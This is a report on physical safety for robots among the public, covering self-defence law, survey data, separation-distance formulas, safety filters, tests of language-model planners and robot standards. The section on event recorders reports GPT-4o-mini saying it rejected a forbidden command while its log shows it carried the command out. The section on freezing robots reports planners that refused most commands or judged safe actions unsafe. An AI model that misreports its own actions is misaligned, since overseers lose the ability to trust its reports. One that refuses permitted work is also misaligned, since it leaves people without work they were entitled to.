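Courts dealt with weapons that fire without a person present long before there were guard robots. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a man whose tools had been stolen later found pry marks on his garage doors. He aimed a loaded pistol at the doors and wired it to fire if anyone opened them. Two unarmed boys came while he was out, and the pistol shot one of them, a 16-year-old, in the face. A jury convicted the man of assault with a deadly weapon, and the Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict.

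He had argued that he could lawfully have shot the boy himself if he had been at home. Courts elsewhere had accepted this kind of defence, but the Californian judges rejected it for criminal cases because guilt would then depend on luck. Someone who sets a trap cannot know whether it will shoot a murderer, a child or a firefighter. A person who was present might also realise there was no need to shoot, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". The defence would have failed anyway, because only the two boys were there and the burglary put nobody's life in danger.

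Cooney and colleagues report that Joh has rejected the comparison with trap guns, which fire when someone trips a wire, because robots will have some ability to tell a deadly threat from an innocent mistake or a petty crime. The distinction is fair for a robot with cameras, but its strength depends on the robot's error rate. If most of the robot's alarms are false, its owner is still leaving who gets hurt largely to luck.

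The Pennsylvania General Assembly's code allows owners to protect property with a device only if it is not designed to cause death or serious injury and is not known to create a substantial risk of either. Using the device must be reasonable in the circumstances. The device must also be of a customary kind, unless the owner takes reasonable care to warn likely intruders. Anyone who uses force to protect property must first ask the other person to stop, unless asking would be useless or dangerous, or the property would suffer substantial harm in the meantime. Hawaii also permits some devices that may cause discomfort or injury, subject to strict limits, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-306*.

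PaintCam's spoken countdown could count as both the request and the warning, at least for an adult who hears and understands it. The danger to eyes is a bigger legal problem, because an owner who knows about it and lets the camera fire at people who aren't wearing masks may create a substantial risk of serious injury.

A robot on a public pavement has even less scope to use force, because the people around it are not trespassing. Its owner could rely on the property rules only against someone interfering with the robot or its cargo, such as a thief. A loud alarm, a location signal and a video of the thief would protect most of the robot's value without hurting anyone.

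### The case for defending a victim

Cooney and colleagues argue that a robot should be allowed to use force to protect a person in its care from immediate physical danger when the person cannot safely retreat. Attackers choose the time and place and tend to pick weaker targets. Victims lose time working out what is happening, bystanders have their own safety to consider, and the police may be minutes away. A cleaning robot or a driverless car might already be there, and it would feel no fear. The proposal therefore concerns ordinary robots with other jobs, which might have to defend someone only once in years of service.

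The robot would use force only as a last resort. It could first call the police, sound a siren, film the attacker, try to calm or distract him, or get in his way. The difficult case is an attack so fast and close that none of this works and the victim cannot get away.

Cooney and colleagues compare a robot's use of force in defence with the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone steers it into one. In the usual version for driverless cars, the person sacrificed has done nothing wrong. A robot defending a victim may instead hurt the attacker, and if it does nothing, it abandons someone innocent. This makes intervention easier to justify, but its outcome is less certain, because the robot may be too weak to help or may hurt the wrong person.

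Because of that uncertainty, the conditions for using force are strict. The robot would have to detect an attack that cannot be stopped without force, be likely to do less harm by intervening than by doing nothing, and be capable enough for the task. Cooney and colleagues doubt that robots will meet these conditions soon.

A robot would also have to work out who is in the right. In Pennsylvania, a person may use force for someone else only if that other person would be entitled to use it. When a police officer pins a suspect to the ground, the suspect may not fight back if he knows that the officer is arresting him, even if the arrest is unlawful. A robot that always helped the person underneath would therefore attack the officer. Friends wrestling for fun would also confuse a robot, and a criminal might stage a fight to lure it away.

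Cooney and colleagues report in their literature review that Peter Asaro has advised against developing robots that use violent or deadly force on people. He argues, among other things, that almost anything can be a weapon, including a stick or a rock, and that people who are deaf, blind or mentally ill need special consideration.

An article on Common Dreams (2022) proposes the simpler rule that police ground robots should use no force of any kind against people, "including pushing, nudging, or pressing them". This rule is easy to check and does not rely on a classifier. But under this rule, a robot strong enough to hold back a man attacking someone with a knife would have to sound an alarm instead.

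### Survey answers from Japan and the United States

In *Robot Self-defense* (2022), Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues asked people in Japan whether they would accept a robot that uses force in defence. Cooney and colleagues, largely the same team, extended the study a year later by showing the same eight videos to participants in the United States, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The later paper covers 304 people in Japan and 307 in the United States. They watched eight-second animations in which a defender stopped an attack, and rated how acceptable the defender's actions were on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded people who gave incomplete answers or gave every video the same score, which left 299 in Japan and 249 in the United States.

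| Attack | Defence | Country with higher acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Human pushes | Human pushes | United States |
| Human pushes | Humanoid pushes | United States |
| Human pushes | Driverless car pushes | United States |
| Humanoid pushes | Human pushes | No clear difference |
| Humanoid pushes | Humanoid pushes | No clear difference |
| Human uses lethal force | Humanoid uses lethal force | United States |
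| Human uses lethal force | Humanoid pushes | Japan |
| Human uses lethal force | Humanoid disarms the attacker | Japan |

Ratings depended on the defender's body. When a human attacked by pushing, Japanese participants rated a human defender highest, then a humanoid, then a car. Americans rated the human and the humanoid about equally, and the car lower. Only the car in Japan scored below the middle of the scale on average.

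In both countries, participants were more willing to accept a humanoid that pushed or disarmed a lethal attacker than one that used lethal force. Japanese participants were also more willing to accept a push by the humanoid in response to a lethal attack than in response to another push, which is consistent with the principle of proportionality. American participants showed no clear difference between those two cases.

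The comparison between countries is shaky. Men made up 69% of the American sample but only 48% of the Japanese one, and Cooney and colleagues note that men tend to view firearms and the use of force more favourably. The Americans also came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the researchers had to discard almost a fifth of their answers.

A bigger limitation is that the robots in the videos never made a mistake. Viewers could see who the attacker was, and the question described the defender as coming to the aid of "the person being attacked". No video showed a humanoid shoving someone because it mistook a hug for an attack, or knocking down a passer-by on its way to help. The survey therefore measures support for a robot that is always right. Researchers could learn more by showing the same videos and telling some viewers that the robot picks the wrong person one time in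 ten.

### Whether a robot can afford to wait

A person who fears an attack may sometimes strike first, because waiting could get them killed. A robot that waits risks only the cost of repairs, so it seems to have little excuse for pre-emptive force. Joh notes that American courts give police officers a lot of leeway because officers make split-second decisions while fearing for their lives. Robots feel no fear, so she asks whether the law should allow them to use force in fewer circumstances.

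The argument is convincing when the robot is protecting only itself. In the earlier example, hitting a harmless passer-by did 500 units of harm. If losing the robot counts as 5 units, the robot should strike only when the probability of a real attack is above 500 ÷ 505, or about 99%. When one person in 1,000 was an intruder, an alarm from the intruder detector had at most about a 3% chance of being correct.

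Waiting also improves the evidence, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Suppose nine in ten attackers hit the robot, and one in 100 harmless people also do, by stumbling into it or patting it too hard. A blow then raises the probability of an attack from 3% to about 74%, still well below 99%.

The best reply is that someone else may be hurt because of the delay. A man with a knife who is three metres from his victim and runs at 5 metres a second reaches her in 0.6 seconds. A robot two metres away that moves at 2 metres a second needs one second to reach her, so if it waits until he starts to run, it arrives 0.4 seconds too late. Asking a human for permission would take longer still. Joh describes the same problem in military robotics, where waiting for approval can waste critical time.

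Self-defence law allows a person to use force against an imminent attack, before the first blow. A rule that a robot must always wait until an attack has begun would be stricter than the rule for a human bystander.

How much this reply justifies depends on what the victim stands to lose. Suppose that waiting cuts the robot's chance of saving her from 80% to 40%, but prevents 95% of blows to harmless people. Let p be the probability that the attack is real and H the harm that the attacker would do. Striking at once is better when:

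p × 0.4 × H > (1 − p) × 0.95 × 500

If H is 100 units, the robot should strike at once only if p is above about 92%. If the victim would die and her death counts as 10,000 units, the threshold falls to about 11%. So when delay could lead to a death, striking at once can be justified even if the robot has a great deal of doubt.

Comparing expected harms can also favour blows that self-defence law probably forbids. If the calculation led robots to strike at an 11% probability of a stabbing, they would hit about eight harmless people for every real attacker. A person who thought there was an 11% chance of a stabbing could hardly claim to believe that force was necessary.

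A robot can avoid much of this conflict by moving into place early and delaying force. If it sets off when the man draws the knife, a second before he runs, it can get between him and his victim in time. Cooney and colleagues end with an imagined attack in 2044 in which the response follows a similar order. A car blocks the attacker's way, sounds an alarm and lights the area red, and a humanoid robot pushes him only after he has grabbed a woman.

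A robot can still do harm by getting in the way. It might block the victim's escape, and Cooney and colleagues cite research showing that robots make people uncomfortable by blocking their path or heading straight for them. If the man turns out to be harmless, the robot has just rushed at him in the dark. He may be within his rights to push it over, and the robot should not push back.

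## Design safeguards for bystanders and property

A robot that must not push back needs other ways to avoid doing harm. Designers can add safeguards that work before the robot starts, while it moves, when it chooses a response, and after something has gone wrong. Each safeguard misses some errors, so a robot in public needs several, preferably ones that don't all fail for the same reason.

### Before the robot starts

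Removing kicks, punches and other striking motions from robots that work near the public is probably the cheapest safeguard. A G1 kicked a boy in Urumqi during a martial-arts show, and the fight in the Saratov shop was probably a routine that someone triggered. Once such routines are removed, a script, a wrong button press or a false alarm cannot set them off.

A public operating mode would allow only a short list of tested movements, such as walking, turning and waving. It would not prevent stumbles, which are unintended. It would also do little to restrict a robot that copies a person in a motion-capture suit, because the wearer can make any movement. That robot needs limits on how far and how fast its limbs can move, whatever the command.

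Deleting the fighting routines is safer than hiding them behind a setting. Libero reports that in September 2025 researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack through the Bluetooth service that sets up Wi-Fi on several Unitree robots. It gives the attacker complete control and can spread from one robot to another. Unitree admitted the flaws and announced fixes. An attacker with that much control could switch off a public mode or install a new kicking routine. The strongest limits are therefore those that the robot's main software cannot change.

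Limits on speed and torque reduce the harm from almost any error, but strict limits suit the arms better than the legs because a legged robot needs quick steps to stay upright. In the earlier example of a shove, the robot had to put a foot down 27 centimetres ahead. Doing so in 0.3 seconds requires an average foot speed of at least 0.9 metres a second, but the collision formula for factory robots allows only 0.62 metres a second for a blow to an adult's shin. Limiting the foot to that speed would protect the shin but could make the robot fall on its owner.

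Padding still helps when the power or the software fails, but as the sandbag tests showed, it only softens a blow.

A fence can protect bystanders without relying on the robot to recognise them correctly. For humanoids in shops, Kiến Thức recommends a clearly separated area, a safe distance, an emergency-stop button and trained staff. The fence has to be sturdy, since a rope won't stop a 35-kilogram robot or keep a toddler from walking under it. In Chengdu, a humanoid left its path and knocked down a spectator in the front row, which a solid barrier might have prevented. A fence doesn't protect the attendants inside it, and a robot could still kick a bottle over the top.

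### How far away people should stand

Machinery engineers calculate the separation distance, the gap that lets a machine stop before a person can reach it or be reached by it, with a formula from the standard ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time the system needs to detect the person and stop, and C is an extra allowance. The standard sets K at 1.6 metres a second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand. For a light curtain, C covers how far a hand can reach through the beams before they detect it. C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects as small as 30 millimetres therefore adds 128 millimetres. Ding and colleagues applied the formula to their G1 in its work area.

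If a robot in a shopping centre takes 1.5 seconds to detect someone and stop, K × T alone is:

1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 metres

A humanoid needs two further allowances, one for the reach of its limbs beyond its base (0.8 metres in the earlier example) and one for falling over. A G1 that falls flat covers about 1.3 metres. Adding both allowances brings the distance to about 4.5 metres. This may be slightly more than needed, because a robot lying on the floor cannot kick at full reach, but an arm flung past its head could cover much of the excess.

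| Situation | Closing speed (m/s) | Time to stop (s) | K × T (m) | With reach and fall (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks up to the robot | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Same, with the 1.1-second stop of Ding and colleagues | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Person and robot walk towards each other | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Child runs up to the robot | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The third row assumes that the robot walks at 1 metre a second throughout the stop. In practice it would slow down sooner, so the figure is an upper bound. Ding and colleagues point out that a factory machine stays in place but a humanoid can walk towards the person, which is why the two speeds are added together. They limited the effect by fixing the robot's route and speed.

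Distance should also be measured from the nearest part of the robot instead of the centre of its base, because a robot can bring a hand close to someone's face without moving its base. In *CALM* (2026), a humanoid approached people with its arms in different positions, and the arm position affected where people stopped it.

Simple distance rules can look safer than they are. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) uses a rule that slows a G1 robot to 30% of its top speed when a person is within 1 metre and stops it when the person is within 0.5 metres. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers that last half-metre in about 0.3 seconds, while the G1 takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds just to come to a balanced stand. The rule was meant to test whether language models obey it, and a show operator who copied its numbers would have almost no margin.

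The formula applies when something detects the person at the edge of the zone. A solid barrier that nobody can get past only needs to stand beyond the robot's reach and fall length, plus however far the robot might stray. Neither arrangement is possible on a pavement two metres wide, where a delivery robot has to pass people at arm's length. Its safety must come from low speed, gentle contact and the ability to adjust its movement as people come closer.

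### Limits that tighten as the robot gets closer

A control barrier function is a mathematical rule that makes a robot slow down as it approaches a limit. Let h be the distance to a person beyond a chosen minimum, so that h is zero when the robot is as close as it may get. The rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the spare distance changes, and α is a constant that sets how late the robot may brake. With 0.5 metres to spare and α at 1 per second, the spare distance may shrink by at most 0.5 metres a second. If the person is standing still, the robot may approach at up to that speed. With 0.1 metres left, the limit is 0.1 metres a second. A robot that starts with 0.5 metres to spare and always approaches as fast as the rule allows has 0.18 metres left after one second and 0.07 after two, and in theory the spare distance never reaches zero. If α were 5 per second, the robot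 could approach at 2.5 metres a second with half a metre to spare, which is far too fast for a machine that needs up to a second to stop.

The rule applies to the gap between the robot and the person, so the person's movement counts too. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second when there is half a metre to spare, the robot has to back away at 1.1 metres a second. If it is too slow or has a wall behind it, it cannot satisfy the rule.

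A safety filter is a program that sits between the controller and the motors. As Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, the filter selects the command closest to the original that still obeys the rule, so it leaves safe commands unchanged. This makes it a good way to catch an operator's mistakes. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes such a filter for a G1 that a person controls through a virtual-reality headset. If the operator steers the arm towards the wrong one of two switches, the filter stops the arm, and repeating the same command does not restart it. A similar filter around spectators might have blocked the kick in Xiangyang, where the museum said the operator had misjudged the distance.

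The mathematics holds only for a robot that moves exactly as commanded, which no real robot does. Lee and colleagues simulated a humanoid whose body parts were 20% heavier than its controller assumed, and whose hands were commanded to follow circles that passed through its own torso. An ordinary barrier function prevented only about half of the collisions. A version with an extra margin for such errors prevented all of them, but only with cautious settings.

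They then tested that version on a real humanoid that weighed 102 kilograms, though its controller used a figure of 96. A person steered its hand towards a small box. When one number was set cautiously, the hand stayed outside the box's safety zone on all four attempts. A looser value broke the rule on all three attempts, with the zones around the hand and the box overlapping by up to 8 centimetres. The zones were larger than the objects themselves, so they could overlap without a collision.

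The robot located the box using QR markers, but a robot in public has to detect unmarked people with its own sensors, and the filter ignores anyone the sensors miss. Suppose a toddler stands 1 metre in front of a robot that detects only the wall 4 metres away. With a minimum distance of half a metre, h is 3.5 metres, and the rule allows the robot to move towards the child at 3.5 metres a second. That is faster than the 3.3 metres a second at which a G1 ran in *Chasing Autonomy* (2026). That G1 builds its barrier function from live lidar scans, so it can avoid obstacles without markers if the scans detect them.

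*Can I join you?* (2026) uses a filter to help humanoids join a group without bumping into anyone. The paper describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions. The filter recalculates at fixed intervals and holds each correction until the next one. It also corrects only the autonomous robots, so a teleoperated robot among them can still cause a collision.

Balance is another weak point. Lee and colleagues note that their robot may still fall on uneven or slippery ground. If the robot can avoid falling only by stepping towards a child, a filter that blocks the step may make it fall on the child instead. A filter that uses only the distance to the child cannot compare the harm from a light kick with the harm from a fall.

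### Detecting contact and confirming a threat

If the robot touches someone, it can detect the contact through its motors. The controller calculates how much torque each joint should need for the current movement and compares this with the measured torque. An unexplained difference suggests that something is in the way. For example, a push of 33 newtons on the forearm, 30 centimetres from the elbow, adds about 10 newton-metres of torque at the elbow. A threshold below that would catch gentler contacts, but it might also make the robot stop whenever it picks up a bag.

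Contact detection is usually too late for the first blow. In the same spring model that gives the safe speeds, the force peaks after:

time = (π ÷ 2) × √(μ ÷ k)

When a robot leg with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits an adult, the force peaks after about 5 milliseconds on the head and 17 on the chest. A controller that updates 50 times a second sends a new command every 20 milliseconds, so the force peaks before it can respond. A faster motor-level program could react sooner, but it would still have to slow a moving leg. Detecting contact helps more with what follows, such as a second blow or an arm that keeps pressing a child against a wall.

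The robot then has to let go without collapsing, so it cannot cut power to all its motors. A sensible compromise is to relax the arm that made contact and keep the legs powered, although this won't help if the contact was a kick.

Adding a second sensor reduces either false alarms or misses before contact, and designers have to choose which. Suppose two sensors each detect 95% of real threats and raise a false alarm on 3% of harmless people, and that their errors are independent. If the robot acts only when both agree, false alarms fall to 0.09% but misses rise to almost 10%. If it acts when either raises an alarm, misses fall to 0.25% but false alarms rise to about 6%. It makes sense to require agreement before the robot calls the police, but to let either sensor slow it down for a possible pedestrian.

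When one person in 1,000 is a real threat, requiring sensors to agree raises the share of correct alarms from 3% to about 50%, so about half of the alarms are still for innocent people. The sensors' errors are also rarely independent. Rain can disturb a camera and a lidar at once, and in the Florida clarinet case, a costume and a pose misled both the software and the human reviewers. Ding and colleagues gave their G1 a lidar-based stop in addition to the light curtain but left it out of their safety argument because they had not established how reliable or independent it was.

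A robot can also confirm a detection by waiting for it to last. Requiring the detection to appear in five images in a row, at 26 images a second, removes many brief errors, such as those caused by a flash of glare. This takes about 0.2 seconds, in which a walking person comes 0.3 metres closer. The delay is part of T, so the separation distance has to increase with it.

A robot should stop when one of its sensors stops working. Bajrami and colleagues included this rule, and a real G1 robot would not move after they unplugged its camera in the middle of an interaction. This was a single check, and it covered only a failure that is easy to detect. A smeared lens is harder to detect because the camera keeps sending pictures.

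### Stop, yield or retreat

When a robot detects a person who might be a threat, it should by default stop, give way or move away. These responses do little harm if the alarm is false, so weak evidence is enough to justify them. The robot should either be unable to use force, which is easier to check, or require a human decision before using it.

None of the three defaults is always safe. A robot that stops may block a doorway, and one that backs away may run into someone behind it unless it has sensors on that side. Yielding works only if the other party goes first. Libero points out that robots from different makers have no common protocol for which one has priority or how much distance to keep, so two delivery robots could each wait indefinitely for the other to move.

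Researchers have tested retreat among real passers-by at least once, in a shopping mall. They first observed how children there treated a social robot. Many children persistently blocked its way, some said nasty things to it, and at times they kicked or punched it. The researchers used these observations to build a statistical model of when abuse occurs. They combined the model with a simulator of pedestrian movement so that the robot could predict a risky situation and leave before the abuse started. In trials in the mall, this reduced how often children abused the robot.

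The robot only had to estimate whether trouble was likely, not decide whether a particular child was dangerous, and a wrong estimate led only to a short detour. The trials measured abuse of the robot, not injuries to children, but preventing abuse can also prevent injuries, since a child who kicks a robot may knock it over onto a friend. The method needs free space, so a robot that children have already surrounded should stand still and call an attendant.

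### Whether language models recognise physical danger

Some robots now use a large language model as a planner to break a request such as "clear the table" into steps that other programs carry out. The planner could detect dangers that no distance rule covers, such as a knife within a child's reach.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a test that draws on injury reports from American hospitals. In written scenarios, the three leading models of September 2025 picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. On video, the score fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-5, 27 for Claude Opus 4.1, and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

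The videos, 5 to 10 seconds long, show a safe situation turning dangerous. Models had to name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk 1.2 metres. In a third part of the test, models had to respect a particular robot's physical limits, for example by not choosing objects too heavy for it to lift. The best model broke these limits in 38.6% of cases. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which used Gemini and other Google models to create the scenarios. This may have favoured Gemini, although people supplied the correct answers.

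Recognising a danger is also easier than planning around it. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot could complete the task by leaving the knife on the table, but the safe plan is to put it in a closed drawer. The team wrote 12,279 such tasks and encoded the dangers so that a program could check each plan. On 1,044 of the harder tasks, the best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but 28.7% of its plans were dangerous.

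Across 23 models, the results closely followed a simple product:

share of tasks completed safely ≈ planning ability × safety awareness

Gemini 3 Pro made workable plans for 99.6% of tasks, and 71.6% of those plans were safe, so it completed about 71% of tasks safely. Among openly available models, the share of tasks with a workable plan rose with model size from almost zero to 99%, while the share of those plans that were safe stayed between 38% and 57%. A larger model may therefore complete more tasks safely only because more of its plans work. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting did best, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was dangerous.

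*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in household tasks with about 12 hazards each. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe single actions but completed only 78.2% of the longer tasks safely, and every other model stayed below 65%. The models received a perfect written description of the room, so errors in perception did not cause the failures. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) also found that models identified hazards well when asked about them but handled them poorly when they had to act.

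Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested and probably do better. The tests also focus more on spills, knives and hot stoves than on strangers with umbrellas, so they provide little evidence of how often a planner would mistake a harmless person for an attacker.

Speed is a separate problem. Bajrami and colleagues tested four small or older models, mostly in text and simulation, by giving them the distance rules described above and a series of commands to move a G1. The cloud-based models typically took between four and six seconds to process each command when given the full conversation. In four seconds, a person walks more than six metres. A small model on a local computer took about 1.3 seconds but broke the rules far more often. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple fixed programs should enforce hard limits, leaving the language model to judge things like whether the robot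 is handing someone a tool blade-first.

Google has built more of these safeguards into its latest robot models. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of whether a planner refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planner stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. The planner also answers faster than much larger models. It is useful as an additional layer of protection, but a separate stop still has to work when the planner is wrong.

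### Remote stops, attendants and event recorders

A remote stop lets an attendant halt a robot without reaching for a button on its back. The attendant can use it when the software has not detected an error, such as a dancing robot drifting towards the front row. If the attendant takes 1 second to react and the robot takes another 1.1 seconds to stop, a person walking towards it covers 3.4 metres in that time. A remote stop is therefore a poor defence against a sudden kick, though it works better for problems that build up over several seconds. For a humanoid, the button should normally command a balanced stand, for the reasons given earlier.

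Designers also have to decide how a stopped robot restarts. In the work area of Ding and colleagues, the robot stays still after every stop until an operator confirms that it may continue, whereas Google's planner resumes automatically. Automatic restarts make sense for a delivery robot that often pauses for pedestrians, but after a blow, a fall or a press of the stop button, a person should check before the robot moves again.

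Attendants need training. The official who discussed the Xiangyang kick said that the robot's operator was still learning the job. Attendants should practise using the remote stop and staying clear of a falling robot, because trying to catch one can cause injuries like the blow to the nose at the February 2026 show. It would also help to have a second person watch the crowd, since the operator may be looking at the controls when a child ducks under the rope. According to Kiến Thức, letting customers touch the robot freely makes an incident more likely.

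An event recorder can show which safeguard to fix after an incident, though it can't prevent the contact itself. It should store what the sensors detected, any threat scores, each command and its source, the joint movements and every stop signal. The clocks have to agree so that investigators can tell whether a kick began before or after a button press. The joint data takes little storage. Recording the position, speed and torque of 23 joints 50 times a second, at four bytes per number, produces about 50 megabytes an hour.

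Video takes up a lot of space and records bystanders who never agreed to it, so the robot could hold only the last few minutes and save them permanently only after a fall, a contact or an emergency stop. The recorder also needs its own small battery so that it keeps working if someone switches off the robot. Ideally, the owner should not be able to edit the record, because the owner may be at fault.

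The recorder must store the actual commands, not just a planner's account of them. In one of Bajrami and colleagues' text-only tests, the operator asked for half speed while a person was 0.6 metres away, which the rules forbade. GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected the command, but the log shows it had ordered the movement at half speed.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Cautious rules can leave a robot with no permitted move, which engineers call the freezing problem. A robot that must stay 2.4 metres from everyone needs an empty circle of 18 square metres. In a fairly quiet public square, with one person per 10 square metres scattered at random, about 16% of positions would be far enough from everyone. With one person per square metre, practically none would be.

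Planners can also freeze a robot. A larger local model that Bajrami and colleagues tested in simulation avoided breaking any rules by refusing 62% of commands outright. In an early run, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, which left the robot unresponsive. *EMBGuard* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a safety check, judged only 42.8% of safe actions to be safe.

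Freezing can itself be dangerous. A robot that stops in a narrow exit blocks people trying to leave, and one that stops on a dropped kerb may force a wheelchair user into the road. If a robot repeatedly stops for no reason, staff may also be tempted to turn off its safeguards.

Modeling the robot's shape more accurately solves part of the problem. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) describes a G1 facing a gap between two obstacles. With a crude safety margin that ignored the robot's orientation, it would not have tried to get through. A filter that accounted for its shape turned it sideways, and it passed. However, the obstacles were stationary, and people in a crowd may close the gap while the robot is turning.

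It is better to make a delivery robot slow and soft enough that a light touch does no harm, so it can move through a crowd at a much smaller distance from people. It can also ask people to let it pass or call a remote operator. A dancing humanoid can freeze whenever someone comes within 4.5 metres, because it doesn't need to get through the crowd and stopping only interrupts the show.

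## Standards, law and liability

A company that puts a humanoid in front of a crowd can leave out most of these safeguards without breaking any rule written for humanoids. General laws on machinery, unsafe products and negligence apply instead. China and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are writing safety standards for such robots, but these are either voluntary or unfinished.

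A standard is a technical document in which experts agree on how to build or test something. It binds a company only if a law, customer or insurer requires it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, says in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that standards are not law, but companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand a certificate.

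### Which standard covers which robot

| Robot and place | Closest safety standard | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a factory | ISO 10218 | Does not deal with robots that move around |
| Humanoid in a factory | ISO 25785-1 | Still a draft, due in 2028 |
| Guide robot in a shop | ISO 13482 | Current edition neglects passers-by |
| Delivery robot on a pavement | ISO 13482 | Draft of the new edition has no requirements for road traffic |
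| Humanoid in a show | ISO 13482, with difficulty | ISO 25785-1 leaves out places open to the public |
| Police robot or drone | Neither ISO 13482 nor ISO 25785-1 | Other rules apply, such as aviation law for drones |

ISO 13482:2014 is the main standard for robots that work close to people outside factories. It covers "personal care robots", which it divides into mobile servants, devices that help a person move, and machines that carry people. These categories easily include a robot that fetches drinks, but hardly fit a humanoid that kicks the air at a fairground. Under the standard, makers should also protect pets and property.

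*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) criticised the standard for neglecting pedestrians and other bystanders, and called for a new one. This matters because a maker can train the owner of a care robot, or at least give them a manual, but can do neither for a toddler on a pavement. Two of the three researchers later ran the child-dummy crash tests described earlier, which supplied some of the missing data.

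The revision began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, which also shows the title changing from "personal care robots" to "service robots". The final text reached ISO's approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, from the Albanian standards body DPS. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

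The new edition will cover personal and commercial service robots, so a patrol robot or a shop's humanoid should fit more easily. It also bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. But the draft described in ISO's *Robotics* (2024) contains no requirements for service robots in road traffic. A delivery robot spends most of its time on the pavement but has to cross roads, so its maker would have to work out one of the most dangerous parts of the journey without guidance from the standard.

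### A standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is the first international safety standard for robots that have to balance. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because three existing standards leave such robots out. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry.

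Franklin says the committee avoided the word "humanoid" because its members could not easily agree on how many arms and legs one has. The draft covers any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This is a better safety criterion than a robot's shape because it covers the machines with the fail-passive gap. It also avoids the dispute between Unitree and Agibot over wheeled bases.

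Work on the standard got formal approval in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish it around May 2028, a schedule Franklin calls fast. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft under review. The next steps are a wider round of comments and voting, then final approval, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work.

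Even when finished, the standard will not apply to a humanoid in a shopping centre. It covers robots in an "industrial environment", which ISO defines as a workplace where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The robot that kicked a girl in Xiangyang would have been outside the standard because it was in a museum, and possibly also because of how its operator controlled it.

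The standard could still help bystanders indirectly. Unitree sells the same G1 to factories and to show companies, and a maker that develops a certified stop function for factory customers may find that including it in every unit is cheaper. Robots used in shows would then stop more reliably, but the standard still wouldn't cover how the shows are set up, because its second part, on installing such robots for a particular job, is also limited to industry.

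A study group at the IEEE, the international engineers' association, covers humanoids in public places. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) describes its proposals. More than 60 people worked for over a year on how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability, and how they should interact with people. The stability work would include tests of how a robot responds to a fall and ways to predict the risk of one. The group produced a framework for other bodies to use, not a standard. The group's leader, Aaron Prather of ASTM International, expected finished standards to take another 18 to 36 months, which would put them between March 2027 and September 2028.

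Oitzman concluded that companies could not deploy humanoids in volume before 2027, because it would not be safe to put them among people without the new standards. He may have been right about safety, but companies did not wait for the standards.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies from 2021 to 2025, found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, cybersecurity or social effects.

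### China's measures

China makes most of the world's humanoid robots and has written more about regulating them than anyone else, but very little of it is binding yet.

| Date | Measure | What it contains on physical safety | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Shanghai guidelines | General aim of not endangering people | Voluntary |
| August 2026 | Industry ministry's plan for at least 100 standards by 2028 | Safety as one field among several | Draft |
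| October 2026 | First six national standards | Top speed near people, control rates | Recommended, from 1 April 2027 |
| 30 November 2026 | Science ministry's ethics guidelines | Human power to suspend or stop a robot | Guidelines for research and development |
| 2 December 2026 | Nine mandatory national standards | One on mechanical safety, one on electrical safety | Proposed projects only |

The Shanghai guidelines, written by industry and legal associations rather than a legislature, came out at the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Under the guidelines, makers should ensure that humanoids do not threaten people's safety and should prepare warnings and emergency responses. These aims are reasonable, but without a test, an inspector could not fail a robot for not meeting them.

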